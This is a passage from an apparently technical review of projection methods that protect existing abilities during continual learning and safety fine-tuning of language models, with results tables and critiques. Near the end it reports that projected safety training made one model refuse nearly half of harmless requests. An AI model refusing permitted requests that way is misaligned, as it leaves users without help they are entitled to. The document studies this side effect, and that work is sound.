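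The covariance KKᵀ has the same null space as the activations, a fact that *Balancing Stability and Plasticity through Advanced Null Space in Continual Learning* (2022) also relies on. If a direction v satisfies KKᵀv = 0, then vᵀKKᵀv = 0. This is the squared length of Kᵀv, so Kᵀv = 0 and v is perpendicular to every recorded activation.

Like NSPO, Adam-NSCL uses an approximate null space. Wang and colleagues treat a direction as null if its eigenvalue is at most a set multiple of the smallest eigenvalue, usually 10 times and in one experiment 30 times. In the layers they checked, these directions together accounted for less than 5% of the energy.

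### How much the networks forgot

Both groups measured forgetting as the average change in test accuracy on earlier tasks, from just after the network learned each one to the end of the sequence. A negative number indicates forgetting. CIFAR-100, miniImageNet and TinyImageNet are collections of small photographs, which the researchers split into tasks with different categories.

| Method | Benchmark | Final average accuracy | Change on earlier tasks, in points |
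|---|---|---|---|
| GPM | Handwritten digits with shuffled pixels, 10 tasks | 93.91% | −3 |
| GPM | CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | 72.48% | 0 |
| GPM | miniImageNet, 20 tasks | 60.41% | 0 |
| GPM | Five different image datasets | 91.22% | −1 |
| Adam-NSCL | CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | 73.77% | −1.6 |
| Adam-NSCL | CIFAR-100, 20 tasks | 75.95% | −3.66 |
| Adam-NSCL | TinyImageNet, 25 tasks | 58.28% | −6.05 |

The GPM figures are rounded to whole points, so a reported zero could be a loss of up to half a point. The forgetting is small, especially since networks without protection often lose most of what they learned, but it isn't the exact zero that the theorem would give on the preserved inputs. The difference could have several causes. The null spaces were approximate, Adam-NSCL allowed the normalisation parameters to change, and the researchers tested on images they hadn't used to record activations. In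 the ten-task CIFAR-100 experiment, Adam-NSCL's loss on the training images of the first three tasks stayed roughly level through all the later tasks, so the projection seems to have worked well on the data it was built from.

Most of these experiments also made forgetting easier to avoid than it would be in a language model. In all but the shuffled-digit test, each task had its own final classifier, and the researchers specified which one to use. GPM did much worse when the network learned ten digits one at a time and had to choose among all the digits learned so far, with accuracy on earlier digits falling by 26 points on average. Part of that drop may not come from changed outputs, because each new digit adds another possible wrong answer for the old ones.

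The measured forgetting also depends heavily on the set-up. Both groups ran OWM on CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks. Saha and colleagues measured 30 points of forgetting and a final accuracy of 50.94%, while Wang and colleagues measured 1.88 points of forgetting and a final accuracy of 68.89%. The two groups used different network designs, and a result from one network may be a poor guide to another, even when the projection follows the same formula.

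Strict protection also made the new tasks harder to learn. In *Towards Better Plasticity-Stability Trade-off in Incremental Learning*, Lin, Chu and Lai (2021) trained one copy of a network with Adam-NSCL's projection and another without it, then averaged their weights. Final accuracy on the ten-task CIFAR-100 benchmark rose by 6 points to 79.79%. The averaged network no longer has the guarantee, because up to half of its weight change, depending on the task, came from unprojected training.

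### Continuous Subspace Optimization

More recently, *Continuous Subspace Optimization for Continual Learning* (Cheng, Wan and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to fine-tuning a large pre-trained vision transformer, an image model with the same kind of attention layers as a language model. Its method, CoSO, first projects each gradient away from a subspace stored for earlier tasks. It then finds the few directions that carry most of the remaining gradient, runs Adam on the coordinates along those directions, and converts the result back into a full weight change. Because Adam works only on these coordinates, its rescaling cannot push the update back into the protected subspace. The directions change during training, so CoSO can explore more of the null space than a method that fixes a few directions at the start.

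Cheng and colleagues state a version of the one-layer theorem, with the bias frozen, but their printed formula does not support it. They write the layer as WX, with the activations on the right, but multiply the gradient by the projector on the left. The projector should restrict which inputs the update acts on, but in that position it restricts which outputs the update can change. Suppose an earlier task produced errors only in a layer's first output. The printed formula would block changes to the first row of W but allow any change to the second, so a new task could alter the second output for an old activation. The formula would be correct for a layer written as XW, as Wang and colleagues write theirs, so this may only be a slip in notation.

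CoSO also builds its protected subspace from gradients, which can miss some activations. An example that the network already handles perfectly has zero error and adds nothing to the gradient, so its activation may go unprotected. Even without this gap, the protection would be approximate, because the method keeps only the directions that account for about 98% of the energy in its summary of each task's gradients.

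In another respect, Cheng and colleagues are more cautious than the theorem requires. They edit only the matrix that processes the output of each attention layer and leave the query, key and value matrices alone, because attention applies a nonlinear function to the results of those matrices. But a nonlinear function still gives the same output if its inputs stay the same, so the induction holds. Projection could therefore work for edits to those matrices too, as long as the preserved subspace covers every position in the input.

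The best evidence that the projection helps is an experiment in which Cheng and colleagues removed it and kept the rest of the method. They used ImageNet-R, a set of artistic renderings of ImageNet categories, and did not indicate to the model which task an image came from. Removing the projection lowered final accuracy from 82.37% to 79.35% with 5 tasks, and from 78.27% to 69.75% with 20. They don't report forgetting separately, so it is unclear how much still occurs with the full method.

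## Guarantees that hold only for small steps

Input projection keeps each edited layer's outputs the same for the preserved activations, whatever the size of the edit. A second kind of projection gives the edit more freedom but a weaker guarantee. It treats all the editable weights as one vector, θ, and removes from each update the directions in which the model's loss or final outputs change fastest. OGPSA, the safety method from Sun and colleagues, works this way.

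### Slope and curvature

Let L be the loss on the data a developer wants to protect, and let Δ be the change in the weights. For small changes, Taylor's theorem gives

L(θ + Δ) ≈ L(θ) + gᵀΔ + ½ΔᵀHΔ,

where g is the gradient of L and H, the Hessian, is the matrix of its second derivatives, which describe how the slope changes as the weights move. Projection removes the component of Δ along g, so the linear term gᵀΔ is zero. The curvature term ½ΔᵀHΔ remains. It grows with the square of the edit's length, so an edit a tenth as long does about a hundredth of the damage.

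Projecting an update away from the gradient g has no effect at a minimum of the loss. Suppose a model has two weights, x and y, and its loss is ½(x² + 10y²). The gradient of this loss is (x, 10y), which is (0, 0) at the minimum, x = y = 0, so projection removes nothing from any update. But a step of 0.1 in y from there raises the loss by ½ × 10 × 0.1² = 0.05, and a step of 1 raises it by 5.

Developers rarely train language models all the way to a minimum, as Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues (2026) note in *CrispEdit*, so the gradient usually isn't zero. But projection can still allow movement in the direction where the loss curves most. At x = 1, y = 0, for example, the gradient is (1, 0), so projection blocks movement in x and allows it in y, where the curvature is ten times as high. A step of 0.1 in y again adds 0.05 to the loss.

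### Protecting outputs instead of the loss

Orthogonal Gradient Descent (OGD) avoids the problem at the minimum by using the gradients of the model's outputs. Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues developed it for image classifiers in *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (2019). After each task, the method takes a sample of training images and computes how the score for the correct category changes with each weight. It stores these gradients and makes all later updates orthogonal to them.

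The loss gradient for one example equals the output gradient multiplied by the slope of the loss with respect to the output. For squared error, this slope is the error. If the model already fits the example perfectly, the error and the loss gradient are both zero, but the output gradient still shows which weight changes would spoil the answer. The loss ½(x² + 10y²) comes from two examples with outputs x and √10·y and targets of zero. Their output gradients are (1, 0) and (0, √10), so OGD would block the harmful step in y, along with every other step in this tiny model.

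Small errors also cause problems if a method averages the loss over several examples. Suppose two examples have output gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1) and errors of 0.01 and 1. The average loss gradient is (0.005, 0.5), and (1, −0.01) is orthogonal to it. A step of (1, −0.01) shifts the first output by 1, although that output was almost perfect. Doan, Bennani and colleagues (2021) describe the same effect for whole tasks in *A Theoretical Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting through the NTK Overlap Matrix*. They call it counter-intuitive that methods that project away from average loss gradients protect well-learned tasks least.

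At a perfect fit, protecting the outputs also removes the second-order change in the loss, because H is then a weighted sum of products of output gradients, and ΔᵀHΔ is zero for any Δ orthogonal to all of them. Lanzillotta, Singh and colleagues (2024) prove in *Local vs Global continual learning* that OGD causes no forgetting if each task ends at a minimum and the quadratic approximation is accurate. But the outputs are themselves curved functions of the weights, so a large edit can still change them.

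### Many small steps

Suppose a network has two layers with one weight each, u and v, and outputs uv for an input of 1. Both weights start at 1, which gives the correct output of 1. The output gradient is (v, u) = (1, 1), so OGD allows steps along (1, −1).

After ten steps of (0.01, −0.01), the weights are 1.1 and 0.9 and the output is 0.99, still close to the original 1. After a hundred steps, the weights are 2 and 0 and the output is 0, even though every step was orthogonal to the stored gradient. Taking a thousand steps a tenth as long would end in the same place, because the damage depends on how far the weights have moved in total.

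If the developer instead recomputes the gradient before every step, the allowed direction becomes (u, −v), which turns as the weights change. After a hundred steps of (0.01u, −0.01v), the weights are about 2.70 and 0.37, and the output is 0.990. The weights have moved further than before, but the output has changed by only 1%. Smaller steps do help here. A thousand steps a tenth as long leave the output at 0.999.

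Farajtabar and colleagues assumed that data from earlier tasks was no longer available, so they could not recompute the gradients. They used the stored gradients instead, arguing that this works as long as the weights stay close to where they were, and warned that large learning rates degrade the method. On five handwritten-digit tasks, each with its pixels shuffled differently, their network ended with 79.5% accuracy on the first task, compared with 60.6% for ordinary training and 93.2% for training on all the tasks together.

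Lanzillotta and colleagues tested the effect of the learning rate directly. On a sequence of rotated digits, OGD's forgetting rose from 16 points at a learning rate of 0.001 to 30 points at 0.1. Forgetting with replay also rose, from 2.6 to 9.1 points, so outdated gradients may not explain all of OGD's increase. The results on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, are stronger evidence that outdated gradients contribute. Between learning rates of 0.0001 and 0.1, OGD's forgetting rose from 27 to 38 points, while replay's fell from 10 to 6.

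A developer making a safety edit can usually keep the preservation set and recompute the gradients, though this takes extra computation at every step. Gradient Episodic Memory (GEM) does this with stored examples from earlier tasks. Hess and colleagues explain that GEM projects an update only if the new gradient points more than 90 degrees away from an old task's gradient. It therefore leaves updates that would improve the old task unchanged, whereas OGD removes any change along its stored gradients, whether it helps or hurts.

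### When the network is linear in its weights

OGD's guarantee becomes exact if the output gradients never change. The output for an input x is then

f(x; θ) = f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)ᵀ(θ − θ₀),

where θ₀ is the starting point. This is linear in the weights, though it can still be a complicated function of x. If every update is orthogonal to ∇f(x; θ₀), so is their sum, and the output for x stays exactly the same.

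Very wide networks can approach this behavior. For example, the network above could be widened to N pairs of weights, with its output equal to the sum of the products uᵢvᵢ divided by √N. If every weight starts at 1 or −1, the output gradient has the same length for any N, so the network can still learn as much from a given movement of the weights. But an edit of length d orthogonal to the starting gradient changes the output by at most d²/(2√N). The hundred steps above had a total length of √2, so the limit is 1 for one pair of weights and 0.01 for 10,000 pairs.

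Researchers call the infinitely wide limit the neural tangent kernel regime. The kernel is the dot product of the output gradients for two inputs. It determines how much a training step on one input changes the output for the other, just as the dot product of two activations does in a single layer.

*Generalisation Guarantees for Continual Learning with Orthogonal Gradient Descent* (Bennani, Doan and Sugiyama, 2020) proves that in this regime OGD preserves the model's output for every training example whose gradient it has stored, after any number of later tasks. OGD needs unlimited memory to cover all the training data. For new examples from the old tasks, the paper proves only an upper limit on the average loss, and this limit gets looser as the tasks become less alike.

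They then tested OGD on ordinary networks, and also OGD+, a version that recomputes gradients for earlier examples after each task. CUB200 is a set of bird photographs.

| Benchmark | Weights per training example | Forgetting with OGD, in points | Forgetting with OGD+, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled digits | 2 | 9.7 | 6.0 |
| Rotated digits | 2 | 17.8 | 8.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 28 | 20.9 | 21.6 |
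| CUB200 | 1,166 | 13.0 | 12.9 |

Recomputing the stored gradients reduced forgetting on the two digit benchmarks, where the networks had few weights for the amount of data. It made no real difference on the other two, and Bennani and colleagues take this as a sign that the gradients there hardly changed. But those networks still lost 13 to 21 points to forgetting, so something other than outdated gradients must be responsible. One likely cause is that OGD stored gradients for only some training examples, while the researchers measured forgetting on whole tasks.

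### Overlap between tasks

Doan and colleagues use the same theory to work out how much an unprotected network forgets. For one old task and one new task, the sum of the squared changes in the old outputs is at most

σ² cos²φ · d².

Here σ measures how strongly the old outputs respond to the weights, d is the distance the weights move while learning the new task, and φ is the smallest angle between the subspaces spanned by the two tasks' output gradients. For example, if the old task has the single gradient (1, 0) and the new one has (0.6, 0.8), the cosine of φ is 0.6. Moving the weights a distance of 1 along the new gradient changes the old output by 0.6. If the gradients were perpendicular, the old output would not change. If the model could already do the new task perfectly, d would be zero and there would be no forgetting, however much the gradients overlapped.

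By this reasoning, unlearning a set of passages should damage related knowledge more than unrelated knowledge. In the *PreUnlearn* experiment it did, but the difference was small.

When memory is limited, performance depends on which directions are stored. Doan and colleagues' variant, PCA-OGD, collects output gradients from a sample of examples and keeps the directions in which they are largest overall. On rotated digits, 100 such directions worked about as well as 200 individual gradients. The advantage was small on shuffled digits, which share less structure.

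In their experiments, current gradients also helped when the kernel kept changing. A-GEM, a version of GEM that needs less computation, recomputes the average loss gradient on its stored examples. On rotated digits, where the kernel kept changing, forgetting was 9.9 points with A-GEM and 16.5 with OGD. On CIFAR-100, where the kernel settled after the first task, forgetting was 31.4 points with A-GEM and 8.3 with OGD.

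### How language models depart from the theory

No language model is infinitely wide. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) proves that the kernel stays stable during fine-tuning if a pretrained transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, is wide enough. It does not show that any particular model is wide enough. Earlier work, summarised in *Where You Backpropagate Matters* (2026), found that fine-tuning a language model with prompts can follow the kernel theory when the prompts and the scale of training meet specific conditions.

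Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026), in *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, tried to bring fine-tuning closer to the linear regime by penalising movement away from the original weights. They used LoRA on RoBERTa, a language model with 125 million parameters, and compared its predictions with those of its linear approximation. When the task was to judge whether a film review is positive, the strongest penalty reduced the total weight movement from 2.52 to 0.29. The KL divergence, which measures how much the two sets of predictions disagree, fell only from 0.54 to 0.32, and accuracy fell from 91.6% to 89.3%. These results do not directly measure damage to old tasks, since the predictions are on the new one, but they suggest that a modest edit to a real language model can be far from linear.

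Networks also learn new features, meaning that their internal activations change substantially during training. In the kernel regime, features stay almost fixed, which researchers call lazy training. Graldi, Breccia and colleagues (2025), in *The Importance of Being Lazy*, varied the amount of feature learning in image classifiers. As feature learning increased, forgetting stayed low up to a threshold and then rose sharply. Wider networks forgot less only if the extra width also made training lazier, so a model's size alone doesn't guarantee that the theory applies. More encouragingly for pretrained models, when each task covered many categories, the features hardly changed after the first task, as if that task had served as pretraining.

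The theorems also assume squared-error loss and plain gradient descent, while developers usually train language models with cross-entropy loss and AdamW. AdamW's rescaling can turn an update back towards a stored gradient or push it out of the null space of the activations.

Memory may be the most immediate obstacle. One gradient for an 8-billion-parameter model takes 16 gigabytes in a 16-bit format, so the 200 gradients that Farajtabar and colleagues stored for their small network would take 3.2 terabytes. *The Ideal Continual Learner* (2023) calls storing all of OGD's gradients prohibitive in deep learning. A language model also has far more outputs to protect. Llama 3 assigns a score to each of about 128,000 tokens at every position, so protecting every score in a 500-token answer would take 64 million gradients. Protecting only the correct token's score would take far fewer gradients,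 but another token's score could then rise above it.

### Input projection and gradient projection compared

| | Input projection | Gradient projection |
|---|---|---|
| What it protects | Each edited layer's outputs for the preserved activations and their span | The model's final outputs on stored examples, or its average loss on a dataset |
| Size of edit | Any | Small, unless the model is linear in its weights |
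| What it stores | One square matrix for each distinct layer input | One gradient per protected output, or the examples themselves if it recomputes gradients |
| Where it fails | The preserved activations fill the space and leave no room for the edit | Curvature, outdated gradients, and averages that hide losses on some examples |

Input projection needs less memory because its matrices do not grow with the number of examples. The projection matrices for all the weight matrices inside the layers of Llama 3 8B contain about 8 billion numbers, roughly as many as a single gradient of the whole model.

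Gradient projection allows more edits than input projection because it doesn't block changes that have no effect on the final output. Suppose a layer's output for the preserved activation (1, 0) is −1, and the network then replaces negative numbers with zero. Input projection blocks any change to the first weight, but gradient projection allows it because the result is still zero after a slight change. Raising the weight by 0.5 is harmless, but raising it by 3 makes the layer's output 2, so the next layer receives 2 instead of 0.

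Ikram and colleagues prove a general version of this for a single layer. Every weight change that input projection allows also lies in a direction where the loss has no curvature. They measure curvature with the Gauss-Newton matrix, an approximation to H built from output gradients. Their method, CrispEdit, removes the high-curvature directions from each update.

In one test, CrispEdit made 3,000 factual edits to Llama 3 8B. The edited model answered 80.5% of the questions about those facts acceptably, and its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 73.5 to 76.0. With *AlphaEdit*, the corresponding figures were 70.1% and 45.5. This comparison is consistent with the exact theorem for input projection, because *AlphaEdit* had to treat many non-null directions as null to fit the edits in. The comparison does not give CrispEdit a guarantee for large edits either. The method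 approximates the curvature, discards only part of it and, in these tests, measured it once, at the original weights. The CrispEdit model's score on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, fell from 58 to 55.

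## Safety training with projected updates: methods and measured results

Most of the evidence so far comes from image classifiers and factual edits. Researchers have also tested projection directly in safety training, mainly on language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They train a model with and without projection and compare average benchmark scores. These experiments can show that projection reduces the alignment tax, but they cannot confirm a guarantee that other capabilities are untouched. An average can stay level while individual answers change, and a benchmark covers only the abilities it tests.

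### NSPO

NSPO, developed by Niu and colleagues, adds input projection to GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. For each prompt, GRPO has the model write a group of responses, scores them, and compares each score with the group's average. If four responses to a harmful request score 1, 1, 1 and 0 for safety, training makes the first three more likely and the fourth less likely. Ordinary GRPO also penalizes KL divergence between the current model's predictions and the original model's, to limit drift. NSPO drops this penalty and relies on projection instead. The researchers argue that the penalty works against safety training because it pulls the model back towards the less safe original.

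The method has three steps:

1. Run 1,000 general examples (a mixture of everyday instructions, school mathematics and programming) through the original model, and compute the activation covariance at each layer.
2. Build the projector from the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are no larger than 0.0005.
3. Train on about 11,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, with another language model scoring the responses for safety. Multiply each layer's gradient by its projector before changing the weights.

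Niu and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, an open model from Alibaba. Both models had already received some safety training. The first four rows below give the percentage of harmful prompts that led to a harmful response, so lower is better. The other rows give scores on general tasks.

| Benchmark | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 7.50 | 0.18 | 13.83 | 0.50 |
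| JailbreakBench | 2.00 | 1.33 | 3.00 | 0.67 |
| SORRY-Bench | 34.15 | 16.81 | 41.88 | 19.54 |
| ALERT | 3.81 | 1.00 | 8.62 | 0.81 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 63.79 | 63.64 | 71.71 | 71.74 |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level knowledge) | 23.18 | 22.47 | 27.72 | 27.68 |
| AlpacaEval (open-ended instructions) | 96.15 | 93.23 | 94.35 | 94.33 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 75.44 | 76.42 | 81.65 | 81.96 |
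| MATH (competition mathematics) | 27.55 | 27.10 | 74.80 | 75.05 |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad problems) | 5.70 | 5.00 | 37.80 | 39.00 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 13.37 | 13.43 | 24.07 | 24.05 |

The results on the seven general benchmarks are good. Llama's average fell by 0.56 points and Qwen's rose by 0.24. The largest loss was on AlpacaEval, where Llama dropped 2.92 points, slightly more than the maximum of 2.67% that the researchers give in their text. AlpacaEval is the only one of the seven that judges open-ended answers to everyday instructions, so its score is the most likely to fall if a model starts refusing or adding warnings. None of the benchmarks directly counts refusals of harmless requests, which Kim and Kim found to be a large side effect.

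Niu and colleagues give standard deviations for these scores and describe them as coming from three independent runs. But on GSM8K, which has 1,319 test questions, nearly all of these figures match the sampling error expected from the number of questions alone. They may therefore not show how much the scores would vary between training runs.

Other safety methods in the same comparison often did much more damage. W-DOOR, which trains the model towards safe responses and away from harmful ones, lowered Qwen's harmful responses on HarmBench to 0.51%, almost the same as NSPO, but Qwen's GSM8K score fell from 81.65 to 57.85. BFPO, which trains on preferences about both helpfulness and safety, did better than NSPO on Llama's general tasks, scoring 97.20 on AlpacaEval and 78.32 on GSM8K. However, 4.16% of Llama's responses on HarmBench were still harmful, a higher rate than with NSPO.

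### Projection compared with a drift penalty

These rival methods differ from NSPO in many ways, so comparing NSPO with GRPO itself is a better test of projection. Niu and colleagues trained models using GRPO, both with and without its drift penalty. GRPO without the penalty made the models much safer but significantly reduced their general abilities, while adding the penalty preserved those abilities but improved safety much less. NSPO came close to matching the safety of GRPO without the penalty and the general abilities of GRPO with it.

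This comparison is less conclusive than it looks. The paper gives the strength of the drift penalty as 0.1 in the main text but 0.001 in the appendix, and it does not report results for a range of strengths. If the true value was 0.1, the penalty could have been too strong, causing the poor safety result, and a weaker one might have matched NSPO.

The appendix also lists a full pass through the safety data for GRPO and 0.4 of a pass for NSPO, so the unprojected models may have lost more ability because they trained for longer. NSPO's results changed little when it used all the data, with Qwen scoring 82.56 on GSM8K, compared with 83.17 on 40% of the data. But that doesn't show how much ability the unprojected GRPO models would have kept with less training.

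Projection added little training time in these experiments. A training step on Llama took 84.8 seconds with NSPO, 81.2 seconds with unpenalised GRPO and 108.5 seconds with ordinary GRPO, which also runs the original model to compute the penalty. NSPO used about 3 gigabytes more memory than unpenalised GRPO.

### A hundredfold change in the threshold

Raising the eigenvalue threshold adds directions to the approximate null space, which gives the safety edit more freedom but protects the preserved activations less. Niu and colleagues tested three thresholds on Qwen. The averages below cover the six safety and seven general benchmarks they report for this experiment.

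| Threshold | Harmful responses, average | General score, average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 4.71% | 59.32 |
| 0.005 | 4.36% | 59.12 |
| 0.05 | 4.22% | 59.13 |

The trade-off is roughly in the expected direction but tiny. A hundredfold increase in the threshold lowered the general average by only 0.19 points. The paper reports three general averages, from 59.12 to 59.34, for what appears to be the same set-up (a threshold of 0.0005 and about 1,000 mixed examples). Repeating the experiment therefore seems to change the average as much as changing the threshold does. Varying the choice and number of preserved examples also had small effects on Qwen.

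The researchers recommend a moderate threshold, but these scores are too close together to identify one. All three averages are higher than the original model's 58.87, so there was no average loss on these benchmarks that a stricter threshold could have prevented.

### How far the weights moved, and which optimiser moved them

The researchers plotted Qwen's weights before and after training and found that they moved further with NSPO than with GRPO, whether or not GRPO used its penalty. This suggests that NSPO does not preserve abilities simply by changing the model less. The result is compatible with the exact theorem, which restricts the direction of a weight change but not its size. However, the plots are weak evidence of how far the weights moved, because they use t-SNE, a technique that arranges complicated data on a flat page and can distort distances.

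The same plots show that the model's internal activations for safety prompts shifted more with NSPO than with either version of GRPO. For general prompts, NSPO shifted them about as much as penalised GRPO did and less than unpenalised GRPO did. If the projection were exact, the activations for preserved inputs would not shift. The general prompts in the plots may have differed from the preserved examples, or the projection may have let some changes through.

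The optimiser could be one reason for such changes. NSPO's equations describe plain gradient descent with a projected gradient, which the theorem covers if the null space is exact. But the appendix doesn't name the optimiser. It lists a learning rate, a weight decay of 0.01 and a 16-bit number format, which would be typical settings for AdamW. If the researchers used AdamW and projected only the gradient, AdamW's subsequent rescaling could have moved the update out of the null space, and the theorem would not cover the trained models.

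Weight decay is a much smaller concern. At their learning rate of 0.000001, a thousand steps would shrink the weights by about 0.001%.

The conference version of Niu and colleagues' paper bases its claim of proof on the derivation and the benchmark scores. They could settle the matter by publishing the projected part of the final weight change. For each edited layer, they would subtract the original weights from the trained ones, multiply the difference by the recorded activations, and check how close the result is to zero.

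### OGPSA

OGPSA takes the other approach and projects updates away from loss gradients. Sun and colleagues' reference examples are 200 instructions from UltraFeedback, a dataset of rated answers, which represent helpfulness, and 200 questions from HaluEval, a dataset of correct and made-up answers, which represent truthfulness. The method computes the average loss gradient on a small batch from each set, then removes the part of every safety gradient that lies along either average gradient.

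This restriction is very light, since it blocks only two directions in a model with more than 7 billion weights. A safety edit should fit easily in the remaining space, but the method doesn't protect against harm from changes in the other directions.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on 10,000 safety examples in three ways: supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on refusals; direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour a preferred response over a rejected one; and SFT followed by DPO. OGPSA recomputes its reference gradients every 30 steps in SFT and every 5 steps in DPO. Training used 128 examples per step, with 234 steps of SFT and 78 of DPO, so the gradients were recomputed about 8 times in SFT and about 16 times in DPO.

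The next table averages their four safety benchmarks and six general benchmarks. Higher is better for both.

| Model and training | Safety without OGPSA | Safety with OGPSA | General score without OGPSA | General score with OGPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, original | 55.8 | | 56.9 | |
| Qwen, SFT | 85.4 | 83.1 | 53.7 | 55.7 |
| Qwen, DPO | 72.6 | 78.9 | 55.3 | 56.5 |
| Qwen, SFT then DPO | 88.4 | 87.8 | 51.8 | 55.0 |
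| Llama, original | 62.7 | | 49.3 | |
| Llama, SFT | 79.8 | 80.1 | 47.0 | 48.7 |
| Llama, DPO | 72.9 | 73.8 | 40.4 | 49.2 |
| Llama, SFT then DPO | 79.7 | 80.0 | 43.1 | 47.9 |

OGPSA reduced the average loss in all six cases, by between about three-fifths and nearly all of it. Safety was similar or better, except for a drop of about 2 points when Qwen was trained with SFT alone. This is fairly strong evidence that projection helps, because the comparison covers two models and three kinds of training.

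Some abilities still declined sharply with projection. Llama's score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, fell from 67.28 to 57.67 after SFT and DPO with projection, and to 43.25 without it. On AdvGLUE, which tests language understanding on deliberately misleading inputs, Qwen's score fell from 77.55 to 69.72 after SFT with projection, and to 69.48 without it, so OGPSA prevented almost none of that loss.

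Sun and colleagues summarise the results with an average gain, which projection raises from 33.98% to 42.74% for Qwen after SFT and DPO. This is the mean relative change across the ten benchmarks, so benchmarks with low starting scores get a lot of weight. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, Qwen originally scored 3.33%, and safety training lowered this to 0.53% without projection or 3.03% with it. That 2.5-point difference accounts for 7.5 of the 8.8 points that projection adds to the average gain. The researchers warn against drawing conclusions from the average alone.

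### What the reference gradients protect

The choice of reference examples affected the outcome. In the SFT experiments on Qwen, using only the helpfulness gradient gave a SimpleQA score of 1.16%, while using only the truthfulness gradient gave 3.70%. Replacing both sets of examples with 200 GSM8K mathematics problems also worked well, giving 3.44% on SimpleQA and 60.63 on IFEval, where unprojected SFT scored 57.30.

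OGPSA may protect the model's tendency to attempt an answer more than it protects knowledge. The safety examples may teach the model to refuse in general, and a gradient from almost any set of questions with definite answers may help prevent this. This explanation is simpler than supposing that one direction computed from school mathematics protects unrelated facts, which would be surprising. The experiments do not test this explanation directly.

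Refreshing the gradients also seems important. When the researchers computed them only once, at the start of SFT, SimpleQA was 1.02% and IFEval was 58.04, hardly better than without projection. With a refresh every 30 steps, the scores were 3.61% and 63.03. This fits the theory that old gradients become less useful as the weights change. But each refresh also draws a new batch of reference examples, so part of the benefit may come from protecting more examples in total.

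Refreshing more often did not always help. In DPO, refreshing every 2 steps gave an IFEval score of 59.89, compared with 63.40 for every 5 steps and 63.22 without projection. The more frequent refresh did make the model safer, raising its score on StrongReject, a benchmark of harmful requests, from 72.64 to 80.59.

Sun and colleagues also tried GPM, the input projection method from continual learning, on Qwen with SFT. GPM averaged 83.6 for safety and 54.5 for general ability, compared with 83.1 and 55.7 for OGPSA. Both methods beat unprojected SFT on the general average, and OGPSA scored higher than GPM on all six general benchmarks. One comparison on one model is not enough to establish which kind of projection works better for safety edits.

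Replay, the main alternative, did worse in these experiments. Mixing 10,000 general examples into both stages of Qwen's training gave an average general score of 54.1, close to OGPSA's 55.0, but lowered the safety score to 73.7. Replay also took longer. SFT took 1 hour 49 minutes alone, 2 hours 56 minutes with OGPSA and 4 hours 5 minutes with the general examples. A different proportion of general data might have given a better balance, though.

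The researchers acknowledge that their method depends on a first-order approximation and on varied reference data. They do not report error bars. On HHH, a test of helpful, honest and harmless answers, what appears to be the same SFT set-up scores 89.97 in one table and 87.07 in another, so small differences between methods may be noise. They also tested OGPSA on Qwen models with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters, where it generally helped but by varying amounts, and they leave larger models to future work.

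### Larger models

The SAVeR² method has been tested on models with 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. It trains a reasoning model on safety prompts and reasoning tasks at the same time. Like GEM, it projects the safety gradient only when that gradient conflicts with the reasoning gradient. For example, if the reasoning gradient is (1, 0), a safety gradient of (−0.6, 0.8) becomes (0, 0.8), while one of (0.6, 0.8) is unchanged.

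Sun and colleagues, the team behind SAVeR², prove that the loss in reasoning performance after T steps is at most

(L/2) Σ ηₜ²‖dₜ‖²,

where ηₜ is the learning rate at step t, dₜ is the combined update direction, and L is a limit on the curvature of the reasoning objective. If a developer halves the learning rate and takes twice as many steps, the limit falls by half, provided that the updates stay the same length. But nobody knows L for a large language model, so the formula does not tell a developer how many points of accuracy might be lost.

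The proof also assumes that training uses the true reasoning gradient. In practice, SAVeR² estimates this gradient from a selection of tasks, choosing those that conflict least with the safety gradient. This keeps more of the safety update but leaves out the tasks that safety training is most likely to harm, so performance on them can fall even if the selected tasks are protected to first order.

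On average, the measured losses were small. Across five general benchmarks, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average score rose from 45.94 to 47.39, the 7-billion-parameter model's fell from 65.50 to 64.82, and the 14-billion-parameter model's rose from 73.35 to 73.84. But the 7-billion-parameter model's score on LiveCodeBench fell from 39.76 to 33.73, so the claim that the method eliminates the safety tax is too strong, even for the benchmarks in the paper.

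When the researchers trained the 7-billion-parameter model without projection, it scored 90.60 on MATH500 and 32.53 on LiveCodeBench, compared with 93.06 and 33.73 with projection. All the LiveCodeBench scores are consistent with a test of 166 problems, so the LiveCodeBench difference would be two problems. Most of the protection may come from practising reasoning tasks during training. When the researchers left those tasks out, the LiveCodeBench score was 30.13.

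The largest experiment trained DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, for 500 steps on 1,024 processors. The model's score for safe reasoning on the BSA benchmark rose from 37.98 to 72.99, while its MMLU score fell from 86.63 to 85.29. This shows that projected safety training can work on a very large model without a large loss of general knowledge. The main results for this model don't include mathematics or programming scores. There is also no version trained without projection for comparison, so the results cannot show how much the projection contributed.

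SAVeR² also shows that a model can largely keep its reasoning scores after projected safety training and still become much less helpful to users. The original 7-billion-parameter model refused an average of 4.67% of harmless requests across three tests. After projected safety training, it refused 47.67%. This appears to be the same model whose general average fell by less than a point in the main results, because the safety scores match. Adding harmless requests to the training reduced refusals to 22.33% but also lowered the average safety score from 98.99 to 96.05.

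### DNAlign

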